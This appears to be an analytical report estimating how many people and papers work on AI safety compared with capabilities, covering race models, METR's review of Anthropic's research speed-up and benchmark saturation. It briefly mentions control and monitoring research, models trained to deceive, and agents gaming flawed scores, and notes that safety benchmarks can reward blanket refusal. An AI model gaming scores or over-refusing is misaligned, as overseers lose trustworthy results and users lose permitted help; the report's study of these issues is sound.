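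Anthropic's objection is plausible. Someone who spends every day training models to be honest may mention only training models in their public profile. And if another 600 employees across the company's teams each spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add 120 FTEs, enough to double Anthropic's count. Outsiders can't tell whether the true number is 150 or 500, but the company could settle the matter by publishing an FTE figure and the definition behind it.

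Under Glass.ai's definition, the count can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If a new search counted them, the company's total would more than double, from 119 to about 270.

### Combining the two counts

The list of organisations has 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, about a third of Glass.ai's figure. The difference is partly due to the definition, since the compiler tried to count only people working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and partly due to the dates, since Glass.ai searched about six months later. The list's figures for the laboratories are probably still too low, because the compiler worked mainly from published research.

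A combined estimate can use the list for people outside the laboratories and Glass.ai for those inside them. To avoid double counting, it must exclude the list's entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which total 85 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs. The high estimate doubles the number of remaining technical staff, in line with the commenter's upper guess.

| Safety staff | Low | High |
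| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff outside the laboratories | 515 | 1,030 |
| Non-technical staff outside the laboratories | 480 | 480 |
| Four laboratories, from Glass.ai | 373 | 373 |
| **Total** | **1,368** | **1,883** |

Probably about 1,400 to 1,900 people worked on AI safety in late 2025 and early 2026. The true number could be higher, because the upper figure doesn't account for the laboratories' claim that Glass.ai missed many of their staff. Roughly a quarter to a third of the total work on policy, governance or advocacy, so the number of technical researchers is well below the total.

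### Who counts as a capability researcher

Glass.ai's counts of 11,000 employees and 373 safety staff imply about 28 other employees for each member of safety staff. Total employees are a poor stand-in for capability researchers, because the laboratories have become large businesses. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

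Research and development staff would be a better basis for the comparison, but their number has to be assumed because the laboratories don't give Olson even their safety headcounts. The table shows how much the comparison changes with that assumption.

| Staff in the comparison | Capability staff | Capability-to-safety ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 11,000 employees | 10,627 | 28 to 1 |
| Everyone except 30% in sales | 7,327 | 20 to 1 |
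| R&D staff, if they are half of employees | 5,127 | 14 to 1 |
| R&D staff, if they are a third of employees | 3,294 | 9 to 1 |

The 30% comes from job openings, so it is probably too high for existing staff, most of whom joined when a smaller share of the jobs were in sales. The two bottom rows come closest to comparing researchers with researchers, but they assume that all 373 safety staff belong to R&D, which Glass.ai's definition makes doubtful. If the companies are right that they have twice as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, the ratio in the third row falls from 14:1 to about 6:1.

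An outsider could best estimate capability staff by repeating Glass.ai's search for research and engineering roles, with the same sources and the same generous treatment of vague job titles and temporary contracts, and then subtracting the safety staff. The two counts would have similar errors, some of which would cancel in the ratio. An old total would distort the comparison, because Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, nearly half of what Glass.ai estimated for all four companies in March.

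Dividing the laboratories' 5,127 capability staff by all 1,400 to 1,900 safety workers in the field would also be a mistake. The resulting ratio, about 3 or 4 to 1, would compare safety work everywhere with capability work at only four companies, leaving out capability researchers at Meta, Chinese developers and universities.

### From a database to a share of papers

Papers are easier to find than people, and researchers have counted them for longer. The method is to choose a database, pick out the safety papers, and divide their number by the total number of AI papers in the same database. Each step can change the result severalfold.

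A count of papers depends on which database it uses. A database of journals will miss much machine learning research, because researchers in the field often publish at conferences or post drafts online. One that covers conferences and drafts may still miss papers that a laboratory posts only on its own website. OpenAlex, a large free catalogue of research, contained no papers from Anthropic when researchers used it to compare companies and universities in 2025.

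The simplest way to pick out safety papers is by keyword. In *AI Safety*, a 2020 study, Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on topics such as interpretability, fairness, value alignment and AI policy. They adjusted their keywords in the Scopus database until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran the same searches in two other databases. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015, with interpretability contributing most to the growth. They found almost no AI policy papers from before 2018.

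Their results also show that a keyword search can include many articles that don't fit today's idea of AI safety. "Fuzzy systems", an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, was a keyword on 929 of the articles, and "decision trees" on 1,017. Few of those articles can have much to do with the dangers of frontier models, though they may well be about making AI easier to understand. The researchers also dropped topics such as verifiability because no search could cleanly isolate articles about them.

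Checking that 90% of the results are relevant says nothing about how many relevant papers the search missed. Correcting a count requires both figures:

true number = papers found × fraction of them that are relevant ÷ fraction of relevant papers found

Suppose a search finds 1,000 papers, 90% of which are relevant, but it finds only 60% of all relevant papers. The true number of relevant papers is 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1,500. To estimate how many relevant papers the search missed, a researcher can read a random sample of the papers it rejected. When safety papers are rare, the researcher has to read many of them, because a hundred rejected papers might include only one or two safety papers.

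### The Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate

Newer counts use trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. The broadest come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which draws on hundreds of millions of articles. ETO defines AI safety research as work that makes sure AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This definition covers bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment, monitoring and control. It leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy research is less likely to qualify.

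ETO's staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to predict those labels, and kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. They used these rules to give rough labels to a much larger set of articles, and trained the final classifier on those labels. This avoids labelling hundreds of thousands of articles by hand, but the classifier can inherit the rules' mistakes. ETO says the classifier sometimes flags articles that aren't about safety, and describes its figures as estimates.

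ETO first put safety at 2% of all AI research in *The state of global AI safety research*. A year later, its *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about the same share. ETO then updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024, as it explains in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of AI articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 | 2% |
| 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
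| 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% |

The last row is calculated from ETO's figures for individual countries. Its *AI Safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. Its matching page for all AI research lists 261,681 articles with American authors, 14% of the total, which implies about 1.87 million. The Chinese figures give almost the same totals. After allowing for rounding, safety articles make up between 2.9% and 3.2% of all AI articles.

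The rise from 2% to 3% doesn't show that safety's share of AI articles grew by half in a year. If the 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 were exactly 2% of the total, there would have been 2.25 million AI articles in that period, more than in the later one, even though AI research was growing. The earlier share may have been close to 2.5%, or ETO may have changed which articles it counts as AI. ETO has improved its data since then, so comparing shares from different updates is risky.

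Safety research makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. The American figure is close to the 5% that the news site Semafor earlier reported for 2017 to 2021. The data cover only English-language articles, so the Chinese figure may not represent safety research published in Chinese.

### A higher share at conferences

The same classification project that found 999 safety papers in 2026 covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, a neighbouring topic such as fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

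This definition is narrower than ETO's, because it puts fairness and most work on explaining AI decisions in other categories, yet the share is higher. This is probably because ETO's total includes a huge amount of applied work, with nearly 200,000 AI articles about medicine alone. A paper that uses AI to read X-rays lowers safety's share, even though it isn't frontier capability research. Papers at the three conferences are closer to what frontier laboratories do.

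The 4.2% is also an average over a period of steep growth. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. When a share is rising, its average over several years is lower than its latest value, so ETO's 3% for 2019 to 2024 could be well below the share in 2024 alone.

Papers on evaluation or oversight made up 12% of the safety papers and 0.5% of all accepted papers. The project counted 164 on scalable oversight, 55 on tests of dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring and 9 on control, for a total of 281. Another 286 were on red-teaming, which could reasonably count as evaluation research, and including them doubles both shares. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers.

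### What AI companies publish on safety

Frontier laboratories publish a tiny fraction of the literature, so counts of all of it give little information about them. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the category that fitted it best.

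| Category | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
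| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

"Model organisms" here are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test safety methods on them. Human feedback is the largest category and the hardest to classify, because it includes both RLHF and scalable oversight. Counting all 31 of its papers as capability work would leave 49 safety papers and raise evaluations from 11% of the total to 18%.

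Because Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other papers, their figures show how safety research was divided but not what share of the companies' research it made up. The counts are also not fully reliable. An earlier version missed relevant papers because of an error in the code. They corrected this in September 2024, but the corrected paper gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another.

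To allow for unpublished research, they also asked how much each kind of work would help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Better human feedback does well on all three, since it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Research on preventing AI systems from seeking power does badly, because the ability to plan and pursue goals that makes power-seeking possible also makes an AI agent worth paying for.

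Regulators increasingly want evaluations, so companies have good reason to develop them, but they also have reason to develop ones that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended outside funding for evaluation research, regardless of how much companies do themselves. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that progress in these areas might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

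This seems a good way to decide where outside money would add most, but a poor way to estimate how much hidden research exists. Knowing that a company would benefit from robustness research doesn't tell us how many people are doing it. The counts are also more than two years old. The three companies had no papers on control then, but Redwood Research, which specialises in it, has since received one of the largest grants in the field.

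### Companies and universities compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers identified 1,178 of the papers, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability.

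Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. This prevented a paper with authors from Stanford and Google from counting as a full paper for both. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The dataset summary gives unadjusted counts of 383 safety papers and 2,157 papers in all for the companies, and 795 and 6,104 for the universities. The two totals add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of the overall total of 9,439. That gap is exactly the number of safety papers, so the row labelled as all papers almost certainly leaves them out. Adding them back gives unadjusted safety shares of 15% for the companies and 11.5% for the universities, close to the adjusted figures. Dividing the numbers as printed would wrongly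 give 18% and 13%.

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about which safety problems the papers covered. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright, where AI products are already in use. They argue that companies concentrate on testing and aligning models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. However, they found those papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so the search could miss a study of how patients use chatbots if its title and abstract didn't mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance.

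The published estimates of safety's share now range from about 3% to 16%, mainly because they divide by different sets of papers.

| Papers in the total | Period | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI articles in English | 2019 to 2024 | About 3% |
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 4.2% |
| ICLR and ICML only | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Generative AI papers from six universities | 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |
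| Generative AI papers from five companies | 2020 to March 2025 | 16% |

None of these shares gives a direct ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers, because the other papers include work on applying AI in fields such as medicine and finance.

### Research that laboratories don't publish

Surprisingly, companies appear to devote a larger share of their research to safety than universities do. A likely explanation is that they keep much of their capability research secret. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* says that frontier laboratories rarely share research that would help a competitor build a better model, though many publish their safety work. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

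A paper count can greatly overstate safety's share of a laboratory's research if the laboratory publishes more of its safety work than its capability work. As an example with invented publication rates, suppose a laboratory publishes 80% of its safety research and 20% of its capability research, and 16% of its published papers are about safety. For every 100 published papers, it has done 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 pieces of safety research and 84 ÷ 0.2 = 420 pieces of capability research. Safety's true share is 20 out of 440, or about 4.5%.

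Companies keep some safety research private too. Delaney and colleagues point out that details of how a model resists attacks could help attackers, so robustness research may be less neglected than its ten papers suggest. Companies may also hold back safety methods that make their products better, or not bother to write up a result. These omissions lower safety's share of published research, though companies probably leave more capability research unpublished.

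Google DeepMind is a special case because it publishes much scientific research that has little to do with its language models. These papers lower its safety share but are not evidence of how it divides its effort on frontier AI. The same commenter considers this a reason not to compare its share with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A fair comparison would at least need to exclude the unrelated science.

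### Labels and weights

Most classifiers use only a paper's title and abstract, which authors write partly to attract reviewers and readers. If "safety" becomes fashionable, a researcher may call a project "safe text generation" instead of "reliable text generation", and the share of papers counted as safety research rises even though the research hasn't changed. ETO tries to limit this by requiring safety to be the main subject, so a paper doesn't qualify just because it includes a short statement about social impact.

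It is hard to say how much of the recent growth in safety papers comes from changes in how papers are labeled. According to ETO, safety articles with authors in India grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 212% for all AI articles from India. Some of that growth must reflect real interest in a topic that barely existed there before, but a change in vocabulary would also raise the count. One test would be to give a classifier only the descriptions of methods and results, and see whether the safety share still rises as fast.

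Paper counts also weight minor and major results equally. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers equally, although a post on a company's front page may represent far more work than an entry in a list of papers. It also misses many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate website for alignment research. This omission weakens its finding that the safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen.

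Weighting papers by citations gives more credit to influential work. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. With about 2% of the articles, safety therefore had about 3.5% of the citations (2% × 28 ÷ 16). But citations take years to build up and measure popularity as well as quality, and a few papers can dominate the total. Strauss and colleagues count 17,709 citations across OpenAI's papers, but say their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has 13,000. Including that paper would raise OpenAI's total by 73%. Whether its citations counted towards safety would depend on how the classifier treated RLHF.

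## Judging whether the gap weakens safety

The ratios in the earlier sections don't show by themselves that the gap weakens safety. An airline spends far more on fuel than on inspecting its aircraft, but it may still inspect them enough. To show that the gap does harm, someone has to argue that AI companies do less safety research than the dangers call for, and that more research would reduce those dangers.

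### The argument for underinvestment

The usual argument rests on four premises:

- More capable models can do more harm.
- Learning to make them safe takes dedicated work, and some of that work takes time however many people do it.
- A developer bears only part of the harm its models may cause.
- Competition penalises any developer that slows down to do more safety work.

If all of these hold, developers will do less safety research than the public would want, and perhaps less than they themselves would choose under a binding agreement. The argument implies a shortfall but not its size. It applies whether the ratio of capability to safety spending is 5 to 1 or 50 to 1, so a measured ratio can't prove or refute it.

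Few people dispute that more capable models can do more harm. For example, a model needs safeguards against hacking only once it can break into a computer network. Risk might still stay flat if safeguards improved as quickly as models did, so the speed of safety research matters as well as its size.

The need for dedicated safety work is easier to dispute, because companies also learn about safety from building and selling products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories mathematically and assumes that half of their normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, though that share is a guess. Learning matters in the model because a laboratory that slows down but learns nothing in the extra months only exposes people for longer to the AI models it already has.

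Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the future profits of three equal laboratories. In Gan's model, each laboratory considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, so it weighs a third of the industry's loss and none of the losses outside the industry. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and the consciences of their staff, but those reasons would have to be strong to make up for the losses each laboratory ignores.

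### How a race lowers safety

The claim about competition has the most theory behind it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

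A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards rivals. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.99, it wins about 51% of the time and succeeds in 99% of those cases, which raises its expected value to about 0.505. The other team has the same reason to cut. Further cuts stop helping only when both teams reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, staying gives a team 50% × 0.5, or 0.25, while dropping to 0.49 gives it about 51% × 0.49, which is slightly less. Both teams end up with half their original expected value, and the chance of disaster rises from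 zero to 50%.

The general result, when nobody knows any team's capability, is:

safety level = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

chance of disaster = 1 − safety level

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

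Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Less hostility between teams makes it safer, and so does a higher µ, because the outcome then depends more on skill and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

One result of Armstrong and colleagues' model is awkward for evaluation research. For the two teams in the first row, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they learn either their own capabilities or each other's. Published test results could have this effect by showing laboratories how close their rivals are. But the main reason to test an AI is to find out what is wrong with it, and the teams in the model learn only who is ahead. The result is therefore a better reason to be careful about publishing capability scores than to avoid measuring danger.

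The percentages come from made-up inputs, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, a team's safety level is a single choice about precautions. Teams can't build up or share safety knowledge, so the model doesn't show what a larger research budget would achieve.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of investment. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

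When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its budget on speed. In a hypothetical example, two firms with 50 units each might spend 60% on speed, which leaves 40 units for safety across the industry. Five firms with 20 units each might spend 80% on speed, which leaves 20. The ratio of speed to safety spending rises from 1.5:1 to 4:1, even though total resources and the firms' willingness to take risks haven't changed.

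In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They can also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, but they raise the risk when there are more. A laboratory that doubles its safety budget after raising a lot of money may therefore be making the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how many rivals it has.

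### Whether a bigger safety share would fix it

Gan's model roughly estimates how much laboratories could achieve by putting a larger share of their compute into safety. In the model, three laboratories put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe over those months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

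Raising every laboratory's safety share to 25% lowers that chance only to 53.6%. Keeping the share at 5% and imposing the common limit on capability research that would suit the laboratories best as a group lowers it to about 6%, and stretches the 18 months to 69. The main reason is that Gan assumes diminishing returns to safety compute:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At a share of 25%, safety research has five times the compute it has at 5%. The square root of five is about 2.24, and learning is about 1.6 times as fast, while slowing the race gives safety researchers almost four times as many months. If the returns to safety research diminished more slowly, raising the safety share would help more. Nobody has measured those returns, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations.

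Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result by modeling two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capability is above a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can increase capability, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Better safety research would still shorten the time the firms spend above the threshold, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from racing.

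The models differ on what happens if one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, and their response depends on how the market rewards the winner. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that competition can also make firms wait too long, because each wants to learn from the others' experiments before launching its own product.

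Experiments with people give some support to the idea that fear of losing ground leads to unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. They also responded to what their opponent did and to the prospect of falling behind, and those who began with unsafe choices tended to continue making them. This is evidence about human psychology in a small game, and companies may behave differently because their boards, lawyers and public reputations might restrain them or add to the pressure.

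*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably cut both the time and the resources left for safety research, and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. The loss of time is easy to miss in a comparison of budgets. Suppose evaluators need nine months to build tests for the next level of capability. If laboratories take a year to reach that level, the tests are ready three months early. If laboratories take six months, the tests are three months late, even though the evaluators have the same budget and the ratio of spending may not have changed.

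### Capabilities at double speed

A similar change of pace may have happened at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted by thezvi.

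The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The size of the speed-up depends on which models and methods the calculation uses, as figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) show.

| Calculation | Speed-up since October 2025 |
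| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

If the speed-up were only 1.1 times, there would be little to explain. METR offers two possible reasons why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

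METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't causing the current acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, using AI in research would account for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR calls this split very uncertain.

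Some of the more dramatic evidence deserves little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These answers came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. Making one person 12 times as productive also doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast if the work then has to wait for chips or for somebody's decision.

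The index also covers only part of what matters. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade and might not extend to "messy" work that is hard to define. METR also gives reasons the index could lead to an underestimate: real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index, and further automation could speed up research again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

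Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

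A substantial speed-up on well-specified tasks seems likely, and "twice" is a reasonable central estimate with a wide margin of error. But the finding covers only capabilities. METR did not measure how fast Anthropic's safety research was improving, so its report can't show that safety fell behind. If AI had also doubled the speed of safety research, safety would have kept pace with capabilities.

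A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives stronger evidence of a lag. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

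This was METR's second such criticism in 2026. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few people and loosely framed questions. A company can make mistakes like these with any budget, but both reviews suggest that Anthropic's ability to measure the acceleration had not kept up with it.

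### Whether evaluation is keeping up

METR has a similar difficulty with its own tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Measuring a very capable model requires tasks that some models fail, and METR is running short of them. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more.

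The effect on precision was already visible with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to limited test data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, so an observer could reasonably have described the model as able to do half an hour of work or most of a day's.

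METR has since added longer tasks to the suite and removed some flawed ones for a new version in 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR and Epoch AI have also developed MirrorCode, which tests whether AI systems can complete coding tasks that take people weeks. The summary site 4o4-ai reports only preliminary results, but according to the project's title, AI can already do some of these tasks. If so, the test won't stay useful for long.

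Other well-known benchmarks turned out to contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, so a model might be unable to score much above 84% without cheating. Four months later, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

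The two kinds of failure have different causes. A shortage of long tasks results partly from fast progress. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the length of tasks models can complete at about tenfold a year, although its author expects a slowdown. At that rate, models would go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in one year, and almost any test suite would soon be too easy.

Money would still help. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks of 160 hours each and paid three skilled people to attempt every task to measure how long it takes. That would require 24,000 hours of work, or $2.4 million at $100 an hour. Designing and checking the tasks would add to the cost, but the total would still be small compared with the $17 million METR received from the Audacious Project, or the hundreds of millions that funders commit to AI safety each year. If nobody builds such a suite, a lack of money in the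 field as a whole is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, funders have other priorities or too few people know how to build one.

Errors in benchmarks look more like a result of underinvestment, because paying more people to check the problems before release would have caught many of the errors. But fast progress made the errors matter more. When models could solve only a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 82 faulty ones made little difference to comparisons between models. Once models could solve most of the sound problems, the faulty ones made up a large share of those still unsolved.

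### Cheaper research and useful side effects

Safety research may cost less than capabilities research, as Anthropic suggests, which is a good reason not to expect equal spending. But safety research could be underfunded even if a typical project is cheaper, because underinvestment depends on what one more project would achieve.

Low costs also make a shortfall cheaper to fix. In Gan's model, a laboratory that raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 10%, and cut capability research from 50% to 45%, would speed up its safety learning by about 21%. Its capability research would slow by about 5%, because Gan assumes that the pace of that research rises with the square root of compute. Those percentages depend on Gan's assumed curves, but doubling any activity that uses a small share of a budget takes little from the rest.

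Capability work can also help safety, as when a stronger model makes a better monitor, but timing limits this benefit. A laboratory can't use its newest model as a monitor until it has that model, and by then it also has the newest agents to monitor. The safety benefits of capability work therefore tend to arrive at the same time as the risks, and evaluators need some of their tools earlier.

### When people or access run short

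Safety research probably has more trouble hiring than raising money. Philanthropic commitments may be about two and a half times as large in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by perhaps 15% to 26% a year. At those rates, commitments per researcher would roughly double in a year, though not all of that money is for salaries.

A shortage of supervisors may in turn limit hiring. Suppose a quarter of the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025 were experienced enough to train others, and each of them could take on one newcomer a year. The field could then absorb 150 newcomers in a year, or 25% growth, however much money it had. Both assumptions are invented, but the example shows how a large grant could go unspent without anyone being at fault.

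The funding gap could weaken safety even if hiring is the immediate bottleneck. Researchers take years to train, so a shortage of them now may reflect a shortage of money several years ago. Higher pay could also attract experienced people from capability teams, who would need less supervision. If hiring is the bottleneck, more spending would probably produce results slowly, which is a reason to start early.

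Access is harder to buy. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people a little over 11 weeks, or roughly half a person's working year. At $500,000 per person per year, the cost assumed for the invented laboratory, that comes to about $270,000. Doubling the budget wouldn't have restored any redacted pages, because Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

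Anthropic's staff also had limited time. METR relied heavily on two employees who it believed knew more than the company's other researchers about measuring the acceleration. They met often with METR's team and collected and analysed data for it. If five outside groups had wanted the same help at once, the two would have had little time for anything else. A government that wanted more investigations of this kind would probably achieve more by requiring companies to provide data and staff time than by doubling evaluators' grants.

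### Whether AI can do the missing research

If AI is speeding up research, it might also do the safety work that people lack the time for. Anthropic's July data is consistent with this, since safety's share of compute was about twice as high in AI-led research as in R&D overall. But the data doesn't measure the quality of the results.

METR learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish interprets the findings the same way, and says AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to model training. Both expect AI's role to grow, or at least think it could.

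AI may help capability research more than safety research, because it does best on tasks with a clear score. A capability team can often tell an agent to raise a benchmark result, but a safety team may not have a score it trusts. Many safety benchmarks mostly track capability or reward a model for refusing everything. An agent told to raise a flawed score will find ways to do so that don't make anything safer.

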